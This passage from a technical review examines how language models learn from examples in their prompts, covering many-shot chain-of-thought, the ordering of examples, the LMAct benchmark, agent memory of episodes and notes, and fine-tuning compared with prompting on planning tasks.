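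A more direct test kept all the geometry questions and final answers but replaced every chain of thought with the one from the first example. With 16 examples, this made almost no difference. With 128, Qwen3 8B fell from 67.0% to 65.8% and Qwen3 14B from 73.1% to 70.6%, which Chung and colleagues take as direct evidence that the models use the reasoning steps. The losses are six and 12 questions out of 479, less than one standard error by the simple calculation. Even with mismatched reasoning, Qwen3 8B kept 8.1 points of its 9.4-point gain from the longer prompt, and Qwen3 14B kept about half of its gain. Much of the improvement must come from something else, perhaps the questions and answers themselves.

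The team then chose examples by how closely their questions resembled the test question. The most similar examples worked better than the least similar ones on BANKING77, but on average across five models they worked worse on geometry, number theory and DetectiveQA. One printed case shows how a similar example can mislead a model. The test question is about a right triangle with an altitude drawn to its longest side. The most similar example is also about right triangles, but its solution relies on 60-degree angles that the test question lacks. Position may also have contributed to the worse results, since these prompts put the most similar example first, farthest from the test question.

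Changing who wrote the reasoning had larger effects. Chung and colleagues had models solve the example problems themselves, then replaced the dataset's solutions in the prompt with the models' own. They also tried solutions from a stronger model. The scores are averages over five orderings of the examples, and Llama's last column is for 90 examples instead of 128.

| Model and task | Who wrote the reasoning | 16 examples | 32 | 64 | 128 |
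|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 14B, number theory | Dataset | 86.3 | 88.1 | 88.9 | 91.2 |
| | The model itself | 89.3 | 92.2 | 93.3 | 94.4 |
| Qwen3 8B, number theory | Dataset | 83.5 | 85.2 | 88.0 | 86.9 |
| | The model itself | 83.6 | 87.4 | 91.1 | 88.5 |
| | Stronger model | 86.3 | 89.6 | 88.2 | 81.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, geometry | Dataset | 23.6 | 22.2 | 26.0 | 32.8 |
| | The model itself, wrong answers only | 35.6 | 35.9 | 35.6 | 36.1 |
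| | Stronger model | 33.5 | 34.3 | 35.6 | 33.5 |

Chung and colleagues conclude that a model learns best from reasoning it can easily follow, and that this matters less for stronger models. Most of the table fits the first conclusion, but Qwen3 14B gained more from its own solutions than Qwen3 8B did, which doesn't fit the second.

The stronger model's solutions worked best for Qwen3 8B with 16 or 32 examples. Accuracy fell by eight points between 32 and 128 examples. This is one of the clearest cases of interference in a reasoning task, and the experiment does not explain it.

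Llama's results suggest a simpler account of self-written examples. Its score stayed at about 36% whether it saw 16 or 90 of its own failed solutions, and it can hardly have learned geometry from them. Examples in its own style may just let it solve problems as it usually does, while the dataset's solutions push it towards a style it handles badly. Llama's score without examples would show whether this is right. Even self-written examples can hurt performance, as they did for Ministral 3 8B in the test by Zhang and colleagues.

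### The order of the examples

On reasoning tasks, unlike in classification, the order of the examples seems to matter more as the prompt grows. Chung and colleagues shuffled the same examples five times and found that the standard deviation of the scores tended to increase with the number of examples.

Their second run supports this only in part. For Qwen2.5 14B on geometry, the standard deviation grew from 0.8 points with 16 examples to 1.6 with 90, but for Qwen3 14B on number theory it was 0.9 with 16 and 0.8 with 128. Each standard deviation is estimated from five orderings of the examples, so it is uncertain by about a third. Still, order can matter a great deal for a weak model. With 32 geometry examples, Llama 3.1 8B averaged 22% with a standard deviation of eight points.

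The team's explanation is that examples work best when each leads smoothly to the next, as in a textbook. To measure smoothness, they represent each example, including its reasoning, as a point e, much as Baek and colleagues did to measure coverage. An ordered set of examples then traces a path, and the turning angle at example i is

θᵢ = arccos( (eᵢ − eᵢ₋₁) · (eᵢ₊₁ − eᵢ) / (|eᵢ − eᵢ₋₁| |eᵢ₊₁ − eᵢ|) )

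An angle of 0° means the path goes straight on, and 180° means it doubles back. The total curvature is the sum of the angles.

Suppose four examples lie in a plane at A = (0, 0), B = (1, 0), C = (2, 1) and D = (3, 1). In the order A, B, C, D, the steps are (1, 0), (1, 1) and (1, 0). At B, the dot product of the two steps is 1 and their lengths are 1 and √2, so the angle between them is arccos(1/√2) = 45°. The angle at C is also 45°, for a total of 90°. In the order A, C, B, D, the steps are (2, 1), (−1, −1) and (2, 1). Both angles are arccos(−3/√10), about 162°, and the total is about 323°. This total is larger because the path skips B on the way to C and then doubles back to it.

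Across random orders of 128 mathematics examples, the correlation between curvature and accuracy was −0.55, so curvature is associated with about 30% of the variation in accuracy. Chung and colleagues add that longer random orders are more likely to contain sharp turns, which would explain why order matters more in longer prompts. This explanation is incomplete because their smoothness score uses the average angle. For points scattered at random in many dimensions, a typical turn is about 120°, and the average over the 126 turns in a 128-example order varies less between orders than the average over the 14 turns in a 16-example order.

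Their ordering method, Curvilinear Demonstration Selection, looks for a path with low curvature. Checking every order is impossible, and a path could also be straight but make huge jumps. The method therefore gives each pair of examples a cost for placing j directly after i:

cost(i, j) = distance(i, j) + turn(i, j)

Both terms lie between 0 and 1. The distance is relative to the largest distance between any two examples. To calculate the turn, a program finds the example nearest the midpoint between i and j, then measures the angle between the step from i to j and the step from j to that example. If another example lies directly between i and j, the angle is near 180° and the penalty is high, so the method avoids jumps like the one that skipped B above. The program then searches for a route through all the examples with a low total penalty, much as in the travelling salesman problem. For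 128 examples, this takes less than a minute.

The next table shows how many percentage points the new order added to or took from the scores in the first table.

| Task | Model | 16 examples | 32 | 64 | 128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number theory | GPT-5.2 | −0.4 | +1.5 | +3.5 | +0.4 |
| | Qwen3 14B | −1.1 | −0.1 | +1.5 | −0.2 |
| Geometry | GPT-5.2 | +5.2 | +3.3 | +5.4 | +0.2 |
| | Qwen3 14B | −0.6 | +2.5 | +3.8 | +0.8 |
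| DetectiveQA | GPT-5.2 | 0.0 | +0.6 | +1.3 | +2.6 |
| | Qwen3 14B | +0.6 | +1.3 | +2.6 | +2.6 |

The headline gain of 5.42 points, for GPT-5.2 on geometry with 64 examples, is the largest of these 24 results, which average 1.6 points. *Many-Shot CoT-ICL* also reports an average gain of 3.81%, which may include runs on Qwen3 8B that are missing from the table. With the new order, GPT-5.2 did best on geometry with its shortest prompt, scoring 81.2% with 16 examples and 76.0% with 128.

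A control experiment provides stronger evidence that order matters. The team arranged the same examples so that neighbours were still close together but the path turned as sharply as possible. The smooth order beat this abrupt order in all 16 comparisons on geometry and number theory, by an average of 2.7 points. The abrupt order scored 1.7 points below the original order, while the smooth order scored 1.0 above it. On number theory, the smooth order was no better than the original. Avoiding a very abrupt order therefore seems to matter more than finding the smoothest one.

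### Reports that examples hurt reasoning models

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025), released with DeepSeek's first major reasoning model, reports that few-shot prompting consistently lowers the model's performance, and advises users to just describe the problem and the form of the answer. The paper gives no scores for this comparison. For models such as o3, OpenAI's *Reasoning best practices* suggests trying a prompt without examples first and adding a few if the output has to meet complex requirements. OpenAI's *Prompt engineering*, a more recent guide that suggests GPT-5.5 as the default model, still recommends a handful of varied examples for steering a model to a new task.

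Wang, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *From Harm to Help*, tested whether poor examples caused the trouble. For each test question, they chose the most similar problems as examples, with long chains of thought written by DeepSeek-R1. They tested five models of up to 32 billion parameters on GPQA and AIME 2025, a mathematics competition with 30 problems. DeepSeek had trained two of the models on R1's reasoning, so the examples resembled their training data.

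All five models did worse with examples than without. On AIME, one example lowered accuracy by roughly 6 to 16%, and three lowered it by as much as 35%. On GPQA, one example lowered accuracy by 1 to 5%, and three lowered it by 4 to 8%.

Wang and colleagues found that the models copied steps from example problems that only looked similar to the test question. In one case, the example forbids choosing two adjacent seats, while the test question forbids choosing a seat whose neighbours on both sides are also chosen. The model applied the stricter rule from the example. A second case is less convincing because the step that the researchers treat as wrongly copied is correct. The number in the question uses each digit from 1 to 8 once and must be divisible by 22, so the digits in its odd positions and those in its even positions must each add up to 18, as the model concluded.

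Hiding the examples while the model writes its final answer reduced the damage, but accuracy was still lower than without examples. A longer procedure did better, in which the model compares the example with the test question, notes which techniques carry over, and then solves the problem without seeing the example's reasoning. This raised the AIME score of a 7-billion-parameter model from 42% to 48%. But letting the model solve each problem three times without examples and taking the most common answer gave 46.7%. Over five runs of 30 problems, the difference is two answers out of 150, so nearly all of the gain could come from the extra computation.

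In *Innate Reasoning is Not Enough*, Ge, Liu and colleagues (2025) report instead that examples usually help reasoning models and that one example is usually best. On the 2024 AIME, a 32-billion-parameter model trained on R1's reasoning solved 10% of the problems without examples, 56.7% with one and 43.3% with five.

The scores without examples look too low, though. The 14-billion-parameter model from the same family solved 6.7% of the 2024 problems here, whereas Wang and colleagues measured 50% for it on the 2025 problems. The different exam years can't explain so large a gap. Ge and colleagues always used the model's most probable next token and ended the prompt with the word "Answer:", and without examples the 32-billion-parameter model second-guessed itself an average of 414 times per problem. It was probably stuck in a loop that an example broke. One eight-billion-parameter model in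 the series did well without examples, solving 36.7% of the AIME problems, and five examples lowered its score on four of the six mathematics tests, including AIME. On this reading, the results of Ge and colleagues do not contradict the others.

The harm also occurs with non-reasoning models and short chains of thought. *Absurd World* (2026) tests simple reasoning under altered rules of everyday life. A 2025 version of DeepSeek-R1 solved every problem without examples and between 88% and 98% with a few, depending on the rules. Accuracy fell far more for several non-reasoning models. In *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (2025), strong non-reasoning models usually did as well or better without worked examples, which mainly set the format of the answer. *Precedent-Informed Reasoning* (2026) tried zero to five examples on 100 problems and found that the best number depended on both the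 model and the task.

One cause may be distance, since a model that reasons at length puts hundreds or thousands of tokens between the examples and its answer. *The Curse of CoT* (2025) reports that accuracy improved substantially when the reasoning came before the examples, so that the answer again followed them directly. Prompt length may be another cause. When Zhang and colleagues lengthened a prompt by repeating one good example, which added no new content, accuracy fell below its level with no examples.

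These results are compatible with the gains that Chung and colleagues measured. Wang and colleagues used one to three examples chosen for their similarity, and similar examples also did worst in Chung and colleagues' mathematics tests. Accuracy might fall with the first few examples and recover with many. Testing one reasoning model with zero, one, three, 16 and 128 examples would show whether accuracy ever rises above its level with no examples.

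### What may carry over to planning

In planning, the steps are themselves the answer. Mathematics problems and questions about novels differ because they require a single answer, which a model can sometimes reach through faulty steps.

The closest evidence comes from language models used as agents. In *Exploring the Necessity of Reasoning in LLM-based Agent Scenarios* (2025), GPT-4o scored 89.1% on one problem-solving task with a few examples and 5.5% without them. A drop this large suggests that the model relied on the examples to put its actions in the right form. Reasoning models generally depended less on the examples, but both reasoning and non-reasoning models lost accuracy without them on tasks that require tracking a changing situation.

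Some of the findings on mathematics probably apply to planning. Question similarity was a poor guide for choosing examples in mathematics, which matches what Zhao and colleagues found in Blocksworld. Examples written by the model itself are also easy to produce for planning, because a validator can identify which of the model's plans are valid. Most planning examples so far come from a classical planner, whose solutions may look quite different from the model's.

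Shuffling the examples several times at each prompt length should be a simple way to check the effect of order. If order matters as much in planning as it did for Llama on geometry, an accuracy curve based on one order could rise or fall because of the order alone.

The length of the reasoning is a more serious obstacle. A chain of thought at Gemini 3.1 Pro's limit of 65,536 tokens is about 150 times as long as a whole trip-planning example, and a context window of a million tokens would hold 15 such chains. Reasoning can be shorter in Blocksworld, where a program can list the state after every action, as the table in the first section does. The same program could insert false states while leaving the plans correct. If accuracy stayed the same, the model would not be using the reasoning.

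## Learning to act from demonstrations in the prompt

In the planning tests above, the model writes its whole plan at once. An agent instead chooses one action, receives the new state from its environment, and then chooses the next. In Blocksworld, the model would then not have to track what the hand holds, because the environment would report it after every move.

Learning to act requires longer examples, because each one is an episode, a record of every state and action from start to finish. The prompt also includes the current episode so far. If the examples take up D tokens and each step takes s tokens, the model reads about D + st tokens before its action at step t. A wrong action can also lead to a state that no expert would have reached, and the examples may not show how to recover from it.

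### The LMAct benchmark

*LMAct* (Ruoss, Pardo et al., 2025) tested whether models can learn to act from large numbers of expert episodes in the prompt. It evaluated eight models from 2024: GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, three Gemini models and three versions of o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model. The prompts contained 0 to 512 episodes of up to 100 steps each and were up to a million tokens long.

For each setting, the team ran 100 test episodes from new starting states, each with its own random set of expert episodes. They instructed the model to work out the expert's policy and reproduce it, without explaining the rules or the goal or showing the model its score. In some prompts they also listed the legal actions or asked for brief reasoning, depending on what worked best for that model and task in tests with one expert episode. If the model chose an illegal action, a program usually replaced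 it with a random legal one.

The models attempted six tasks. In the grid world, the model moves a player to a target on an empty 10-by-10 floor. In tic-tac-toe, it plays against an opponent that moves at random, and in chess it plays against the program Stockfish, set to its weakest level and then weakened further. The other tasks are solving small crosswords with easy clues, making a simulated cheetah run, and playing the Atari shooting game Phoenix. The table shows each model's best score with one expert episode. In tic-tac-toe and chess, a win counts as 1, a draw as 0 and a loss as −1.

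| Task | Expert or highest possible score | GPT-4o | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Effect of more episodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid world | 1 | 0.76 | 0.51 | Depends on how the prompt shows the grid |
| Tic-tac-toe | 0.85 | 0.20 | 0.08 | Two o1 models improve to expert level |
| Crosswords | About 10 words | 6.7 | 5.5 | Little; two models get worse |
| Chess | 1 | −0.63 | −0.90 | Little |
| Cheetah | 37.4 | 11.0 | 18.0 | Mostly worse after one or two |
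| Phoenix | 459.9 | 10.0 | 21.9 | None after the first |

Most models largely solved the grid world when given the right number of episodes and the right format for the grid. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 reached the target every time after a single expert episode. But the models nearly always lost at chess. The best single-episode result was GPT-4o's score of −0.63, which is equivalent to 63 more losses than wins in 100 games.

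Crossword scores ranged from two words for Gemini 1.5 Flash to nearly ten for o1-preview, and mostly did not change with the number of demonstration episodes. This is unsurprising, since a solved crossword shows how to enter a word but rarely gives the answer to a new clue.

On Phoenix, every model did worse than random play. The game fires one shot per button press, so the player must release the button between shots. The models tended to repeat the same action and so rarely fired, whereas random play releases the button often. Phoenix episodes also fill a context window quickly. Gemini counts each image as 258 tokens, so a 100-step episode, about six seconds of play, takes at least 25,800 tokens. A million tokens therefore hold fewer than 40 episodes.

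Tic-tac-toe shows the clearest gain from a many-shot prompt. o1-mini's score rose from 0.45 with one expert episode to about 0.85, the expert's level, with 256 episodes, a difference of roughly four standard errors. Tic-tac-toe has only a few thousand positions, so 256 games may include many of the positions that come up in a test, and the model could copy the expert's moves. Chess games soon reach positions that appear in none of the examples.

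### In-context interference

Ruoss and colleagues found what they call "in-context interference" in the cheetah task and in the text version of the grid world. The models still chose mostly legal actions, but worse ones.

Ruoss and colleagues presented the same grid world task in three formats: text that names all 144 cells, including the walls, at every step; only the coordinates of the player and the target; and an image. As the number of episodes grew, Gemini 1.5 Pro got worse with the text grid but better with coordinates and with images. The text grid takes up far more tokens than the coordinates, but probably not many more than an image, so length alone doesn't explain the difference. The long rows of nearly identical words may be harder for the model to read as a two-dimensional map, and more episodes add more of them.

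The reasoning model o1-preview failed in a different way, with almost all its actions illegal when the prompt contained two or more expert episodes in coordinate form. The team capped the o1 models' output at 8,192 tokens, including their hidden reasoning. In a test with one expert episode, o1-preview needed between 4,096 and 8,192 tokens to perform best, and with a lower cap it often ran out of tokens before naming an action. The cap could explain some of its decline if longer prompts lead to longer reasoning.

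To check that models could use an episode at all, the team ran a control in which the prompt contained one episode and the test repeated it. The model only had to find the current step and copy the expert's action. All the models except o1-mini generally did well. However, the control does not test whether a model can find the right step among hundreds of episodes, as the longest prompts require.

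Ruoss and colleagues offer two possible explanations for the weak effect of additional episodes. Demonstrations may be a poor way to tell a model what to do, or models may have trouble using a long context in which almost every part matters. The results also fit a third explanation, that the episodes often lack what the model needs. The model had already learned the rules of chess, and in many of the tests the prompt listed the legal moves, but it lacked the ability to find good ones. Expert games, like solved itineraries, leave out the search that produced them.

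Some later evidence supports the first two explanations. *CL-bench* (2026) tests whether leading models can learn new material from a long text and apply it. On the hardest kinds of task, such as working out laws from experimental data, they solved 11.8% on average, and many of the failures came from ignoring information in the text. *RoboSSM* (2025) tests robot controllers trained specifically to imitate demonstrations in the prompt. One controller, ICRT, became much less accurate as soon as the prompt contained more demonstrations than its training prompts had, while a controller with a different architecture handled the longer prompts much better. General-purpose models were probably trained on few prompts with hundreds of demonstrations, so they may have the same weakness.

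No one seems to have published LMAct results for models from 2025 or 2026, and those models might do much better. The closest newer result comes second-hand from *Recursive Video In-Context Learning for Agentic Robot* (2026), which cites another team's finding that one demonstration brings no overall gain when a language model chooses a robot's actions directly. The paper adds that an agent making hundreds of decisions may need different parts of a demonstration at different times.

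### Agents that reuse their own episodes

Many agents already choose their examples step by step, and they can collect the examples themselves. Sarukkai and colleagues started with a handful of human-written episodes, let GPT-4o-mini attempt a series of training tasks, and added each successful episode to a collection. Before each decision, a program searched the collection for the six or ten episodes that best matched the agent's goal, plan and latest reasoning, and put the relevant parts in the prompt.

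On ALFWorld, where an agent types commands to find and move objects around a simulated house, success on new tasks rose from 73% to 89%. Success rates also rose from 75% to 79% on database queries and from 55% to 64% on Wordcraft, a game of combining elements. For comparison, the larger GPT-4o solved 88% of the ALFWorld tasks with only the human-written episodes.

The gain from adding episodes shrinks as the collection grows, much as it does in the planning curves. The first 100 training tasks raised ALFWorld success by 11 points to 84%, and the next 3,400 added only five more points. Sarukkai and colleagues explain that each new episode comes up less often in a larger collection and influences fewer decisions. Results also differed considerably between runs of the same procedure, because an early episode affects which later tasks the agent solves and how. When the team built five collections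 in parallel and combined their best episodes, ALFWorld success reached 93%.

A larger collection can also make an agent perform worse. *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents* (Xiong, Lin et al., 2025) compares four rules for deciding what to store, using an agent that answers questions about patient records by writing code, one that plans a car's path, and one that identifies network attacks. The table gives the percentage of successes, with the final number of stored episodes in brackets.

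| Agent | No additions | Everything | Approved by a model | Checked against the right answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patient records | 16.9 (100) | 13.0 (2,411) | 31.4 (1,881) | 38.9 (1,012) |
| Driving | 40.5 (180) | 32.5 (2,125) | 37.0 (1,161) | 50.9 (1,178) |
| Network attacks | 60.3 (100) | 60.0 (1,300) | 60.7 (1,083) | 63.3 (860) |

The patient-records agent did worse with 2,411 unfiltered episodes than with the original 100, and three times as well with 1,012 correct ones. The prompts were equally short in every column, since the three agents retrieved four, one and three episodes, so the difference must come from which episodes the prompts contained.

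Xiong and colleagues trace the harm to what they call experience-following. The more a stored task resembles the new one, the more closely the agent's output resembles the stored output. This helps when the stored output is right, but when it is wrong, the agent tends to copy the mistake, which can spread further if the new episode is also stored. A closely matching episode with a wrong output can therefore do more damage than an irrelevant one. In classical planning, a validator could keep invalid plans out of the collection without human help, but few everyday tasks have such a reliable check.

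### Written notes instead of episodes

An agent can also keep written lessons from its episodes. In *Agentic Context Engineering*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) use one model in three roles: attempting a task, reviewing the attempt for lessons, and turning the lessons into short list entries. Each entry has a counter for how often it helped or did harm. An ordinary program adds new entries and removes near-duplicates, so the model never rewrites the whole list.

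This precaution is meant to prevent a failure seen in Dynamic Cheatsheet, an earlier system in which the model rewrites all its notes after each task. After 60 tasks, the notes had grown to 18,282 tokens and accuracy was 66.7%. At the next step, the model condensed them to 122 tokens, and accuracy fell to 57.1%, below the 63.7% the model had scored without notes.

Zhang and colleagues also compared their notes with a many-shot prompt on AppWorld, where an agent writes code to operate apps such as email. The score averages the success rates for single tasks and for groups of related tasks. DeepSeek-V3.1 scored 42.4% without help. A prompt with all the training examples, or as many as would fit, raised this to 46.0%, while the notes raised it to 59.4%. On two financial tests, the many-shot prompt raised the score only from 69.1% to 69.6%, while the notes raised it to 81.9%.

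The comparison also reflects how the notes were written. The model went over the training tasks up to five times and used feedback on its own attempts, which the many-shot prompt did not include. The method depends on that feedback. When Zhang and colleagues withheld the correct answers on one of the financial tests and let the model add to its notes during the test, accuracy fell from 70.7% to 67.3%.

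Two further studies test notes against episodes more directly, and their results conflict. *ReasoningBank* (Ouyang, Yan and colleagues, 2025) tested agents on about 680 tasks on simulated websites. Its method draws lessons from both successes and failures, as judged by the model itself, and retrieves the lessons relevant to a new task. The comparison system, Synapse, retrieves past episodes instead.

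| Model | No memory | Past episodes | Notes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 40.5% | 42.1% | 48.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 46.7% | 47.7% | 53.9% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 41.7% | 42.6% | 46.3% |

Each score has a standard error of about two points, so the gains from past episodes could be due to chance. The gains from notes are larger and probably real.

Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026), in *More Memory, Worse Agents*, found the opposite with three open models in three environments: ALFWorld, an online shop and a set of simulated science experiments. Averaged over the nine combinations of model and environment, the success rate was 40.6% for a basic agent without memory, 53.5% with retrieved episodes, 49.0% with retrieved notes and 49.3% with both.

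They argue that a faulty note leads to faulty episodes, from which the model derives the same faulty note again. Deleting the note does not help if the episodes remain. To prevent this, they store only episodes, write fresh notes for each task when past results suggest that notes will help, and discard the notes afterwards. This raised the average to 59.9%. On ALFWorld, Llama 4 Scout solved 54.7% of the tasks when it discarded the notes and 26.7% when it kept them.

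The two studies use different models, tasks and procedures for writing notes, so they do not show whether notes or episodes are better in general. But Wang and colleagues' results suggest that condensing episodes into notes is useful, and that much of the risk comes from keeping the notes.

### Length and relevance

The agents that store thousands of episodes retrieve ten or fewer at a time, so the growth of these collections is not evidence that long prompts help. As a collection grows, the prompt stays about the same length, but the retrieved episodes match the task better.

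In the studies that varied the number of retrieved episodes, a few were enough. *Memento* (2025) describes a research agent that looks up past plans along with a record of whether they worked. The agent did best with four plans, and its results were flat or slightly worse with more, up to 32. Wang and colleagues found that five episodes worked better than one or ten. LMAct, which fills the prompt with random episodes, shows little benefit from hundreds of them on most tasks.

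These results favour relevance over length, but no study here tests the same agent with both a few retrieved episodes and as many as its window can hold. Zhang and colleagues come closest with their AppWorld prompt, but they did not test retrieved examples. Similarity alone also does not make an example useful. In the mathematics test where three worked solutions lowered Ministral 3 8B's accuracy, Zhang and colleagues also replaced random solutions with retrieved ones, and accuracy fell from 68.1% to 26.5%. The retrieved solutions came from harder problems and were much longer, so this test also does not separate the effect of similarity from that of length.

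Notes thousands of tokens long can be useful, as the collapse from 18,282 tokens to 122 shows, but the best length varies widely. In *Meta Context Engineering via Agentic Skill Evolution* (2026), a model also improves its own method of writing notes. The resulting contexts ranged from 1,500 to 86,000 tokens across tasks, and the approach did better than *Agentic Context Engineering* with fewer tokens. An agent that operates many apps may need pages of detail about each one, while the number puzzle Game of 24 may need only one rule.

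## Training on the examples instead of prompting with them

The agents in the previous section keep what they have learned in stored episodes or notes, while fine-tuning stores it in the model's weights. The solved problems that would fill a many-shot prompt become training data, and the model later answers new problems without the solved ones in its prompt.

### What fine-tuning changes

During fine-tuning, the model reads a problem x and computes how likely it would be to write the stored solution y. For n solved problems, the quantity to minimise, called the loss, is

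L(θ) = −log p(y₁ | x₁, θ) − … − log p(yₙ | xₙ, θ)

where θ stands for the weights. The loss is low when the model gives the stored solutions a high probability. A training program calculates how the loss depends on each weight, moves the weights slightly in the direction that lowers it, and repeats this for hundreds or thousands of steps.

A fine-tuned model retains what it learned in training, so later prompts need to contain only the new problem. But if the task changed so that the Blocksworld hand could hold two blocks, the model would need new data and another training run, whereas a user could put new examples in a prompt immediately. Fine-tuning can also weaken abilities that the fine-tuning data do not exercise.

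Full fine-tuning adjusts every weight. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) uses fewer resources because it leaves the original weights alone and trains a small addition to them. If W is a table of weights with d rows and d columns, LoRA replaces it with W + BA, where B has d rows and r columns and A has r rows and d columns. For d = 4,096 and r = 16, W has 16.8 million numbers, while B and A together have 131,072, less than 1% of that. A user can keep a separate addition, called an adapter, for each task.

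### Blocksworld and Logistics after fine-tuning

Bohnet and colleagues fine-tuned Gemini 1.0 S, the small model that did worst in their prompting tests, on plans from Fast Downward. They describe these plans as optimal, but one Logistics plan printed in the paper has 21 actions when 19 would be enough, so some may not be optimal. They trained the model for 5,000 steps, kept the version that did best on validation problems, and tested it on 500 other problems. For the results in the table, the prompt examples and training problems were as difficult as the test problems. The prompts had 70 examples in Blocksworld and 30 in Logistics.

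| Test problems | Gemini 1.0 S, prompted | Gemini 1.5 Pro, prompted | Gemini 1.0 S, fine-tuned | Training problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld, 3–7 blocks | 12.4% | 46.3% | 96.3% | 28,386 |
| Blocksworld, 8–9 blocks | 1.7% | 18.4% | 92.6% | 3,995 |
| Blocksworld, 8–20 blocks | – | – | 67.0% | 4,160 |
| Logistics, 1–2 packages | 10.0% | 56.4% | 99.8% | 13,483 |
| Logistics, 3–5 packages | 0.7% | 8.0% | 63.4% | 13,483 |

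The trained model beats a much larger prompted one in every comparison, but it also had between 57 and about 450 times as many examples. At roughly 400 tokens each, its 28,386 Blocksworld problems come to more than 11 million tokens, over ten times what a current context window holds. The experiment shows what training can do with a practically unlimited supply of solved problems, but not which method makes better use of 70 examples.

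One result suggests that a few thousand training problems are enough, though the paper does not vary the amount of training data. The model trained on 3,995 problems with eight or nine blocks solved 96.0% of the problems with three to seven blocks, almost as many as the model trained on seven times as many problems of that size.

The prompted scores are also lower than they could be. A later version of Gemini 1.5 Pro reached 79.5% on the smaller Blocksworld problems when it had the rules in its prompt and criticised its own plans. Training still scores higher, but by 17 points instead of 50.

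Recall of the training data may account for part of the Blocksworld score. Five blocks can be arranged in 501 ways, which gives about 250,000 pairs of start and goal, or about 2,100 distinct patterns if pairs that differ only in the names of the blocks count as one. The team sampled each size from three to seven blocks equally often, so the training set must include several thousand five-block problems and probably covers most of these patterns. Seven blocks allow about 280,000 patterns, far more than the set could cover. The model also solved 81.6% of the problems with eight or nine blocks after training only on smaller ones, so it must have done more than memorize cases.

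### Problems larger than the training problems

Problems with up to 20 blocks, or with more packages than in training, were much harder for the model:

| Trained on | Tested on | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld, 3–7 blocks | 8–9 blocks | 81.6% |
| Blocksworld, 3–7 blocks | 8–20 blocks | 34.2% |
| Blocksworld, 8–20 blocks | 3–7 blocks | 98.3% |
| Logistics, 1–2 packages | 3–5 packages | 10.8% |
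| Logistics, 3–5 packages | 1–2 packages | 98.0% |

Gemini 1.0 S solved 0.3% of the hard delivery problems when prompted and 10.8% after training on 13,483 easy ones. This was no better than the larger Gemini 1.5 Pro, which solved 11.3% with 30 easy examples in its prompt.

Prompting may even be more accurate than fine-tuning on large Blocksworld problems. In tests by Zhao and colleagues, Gemini 1.5 Pro solved 40.7% of problems with eight to 20 blocks when prompted with about 14 well-chosen examples of three to seven blocks. The fine-tuned model solved 34.2%. However, the two teams used different test sets, and the difference is just under two standard errors.

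Training on hard problems transferred almost perfectly to easy ones in both domains. It also worked better for hard problems than training on easy ones did, whereas in the Blocksworld prompts, easy examples worked best.

Bohnet and colleagues also counted the failures of the model trained on easy deliveries. The table compares these counts with those from the first section, which are for the model trained on hard deliveries. Both columns cover 500 problems with three to five packages.

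| Outcome | Trained on 3–5 packages | Trained on 1–2 packages |
|---|---|---|
| Valid plan | 317 | 54 |
| Forbidden action | 57 | 180 |
| Goal not reached | 125 | 237 |
| Nonexistent action | 1 | 29 |

Easy and hard problems have the same rules, and the 13,483 easy deliveries must have included every action many times. Yet the model trained on them broke a rule three times as often and invented an action in 29 plans. It had apparently learned to follow the rules only in plans similar in size to those it had seen in training.

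In Blocksworld, the model trained on small problems made most of its forbidden moves near the beginning of the plan, so the accumulation of errors over a long plan was not the only cause. Bohnet and colleagues also report that the model had learned to tie certain actions to certain step numbers, since forbidden *stack* and *unstack* actions never occurred at the same step. They attribute this pattern to a bias in the training data, but the rules of Blocksworld explain it equally well. The hand starts empty and can hold only one block, so odd-numbered actions must lift a block and even-numbered actions must set it down.

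### Comparisons with the same data

Studies that compare fine-tuning and prompting on the same examples have reached conflicting results. Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025), in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, found that prompting usually generalises more flexibly. They fine-tuned Gemini 1.5 Flash on a set of facts or put the facts in its prompt, then asked it questions whose answers follow from the facts but are not stated in them.

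One dataset describes fictional celebrities in 3,600 short examples, such as the name "Daphne Barrington" followed by the film she directed. In the test, the model is given the description and must supply the name. With the whole dataset in the prompt, the model was almost always right. After fine-tuning, it was almost always wrong and did worse than guessing, because it favored names that had appeared as answers in training.

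A second dataset has 2,200 short articles about 110 categories of animals and objects, with invented words in place of real ones. From "gruds are abmes" and "abmes are rony", the model should conclude that gruds are rony. Prompting did moderately better than training overall, with the largest advantage on such conclusions and on reversed statements. Neither method did well on categories about which the articles give only one fact. Longer prompts caused interference, so the prompts for the largest datasets contained only an eighth of the documents, and prompting still did better.

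These are tests of factual knowledge, and planning is closer to a skill. In a preliminary experiment, Lampinen and colleagues also taught the model an invented procedure for transforming formulas, in which, for example, sin becomes "meep" and bˣ becomes xᵇ. Prompting did better than fine-tuning with few examples, but its score hardly changed as the number of examples grew, while fine-tuning kept improving.

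The advantage of prompting also depends on the model. On some questions, including those that combine two facts, a smaller version of Gemini 1.5 Flash did worse with the documents in its prompt than after fine-tuning. Fine-tuning worked better at both model sizes when the team added rephrasings, reversals and conclusions that the model had written from the documents to the training set. Fine-tuning on this larger set often did better than prompting, but it took extra computation before training.

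Ghosh, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models*, avoided prior knowledge by teaching models artificial languages. Each language comes from a set of rewriting rules, such as one that turns a symbol into "3 1" or "1 2 3" with equal probability. The team gave 18 open models (0.5 to 13 billion parameters) between one and 1,024 strings from a language, either as training data or in the prompt.

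They then checked whether a model gave new correct strings a higher probability than strings with one wrong edit. The score is the chance that a random correct string outranks a random incorrect one, so 0.5 matches guessing and 1 is perfect. Every model passed 0.99 after fine-tuning on enough strings, such as 512. With up to 32 strings in the prompt, average scores ranged from 0.59 for the Llama 3 family to 0.78 for Qwen. With equal numbers of strings, fine-tuning also did better than prompting in most models, although Mistral 7B, Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 2 7B came close with prompting.

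Ghosh and colleagues next changed between one and five rules of the language. Fine-tuning lost its advantage, and both methods did well only on the language with one changed rule. Fine-tuned planners had similar trouble with larger problems, but in those tests only the size changed.

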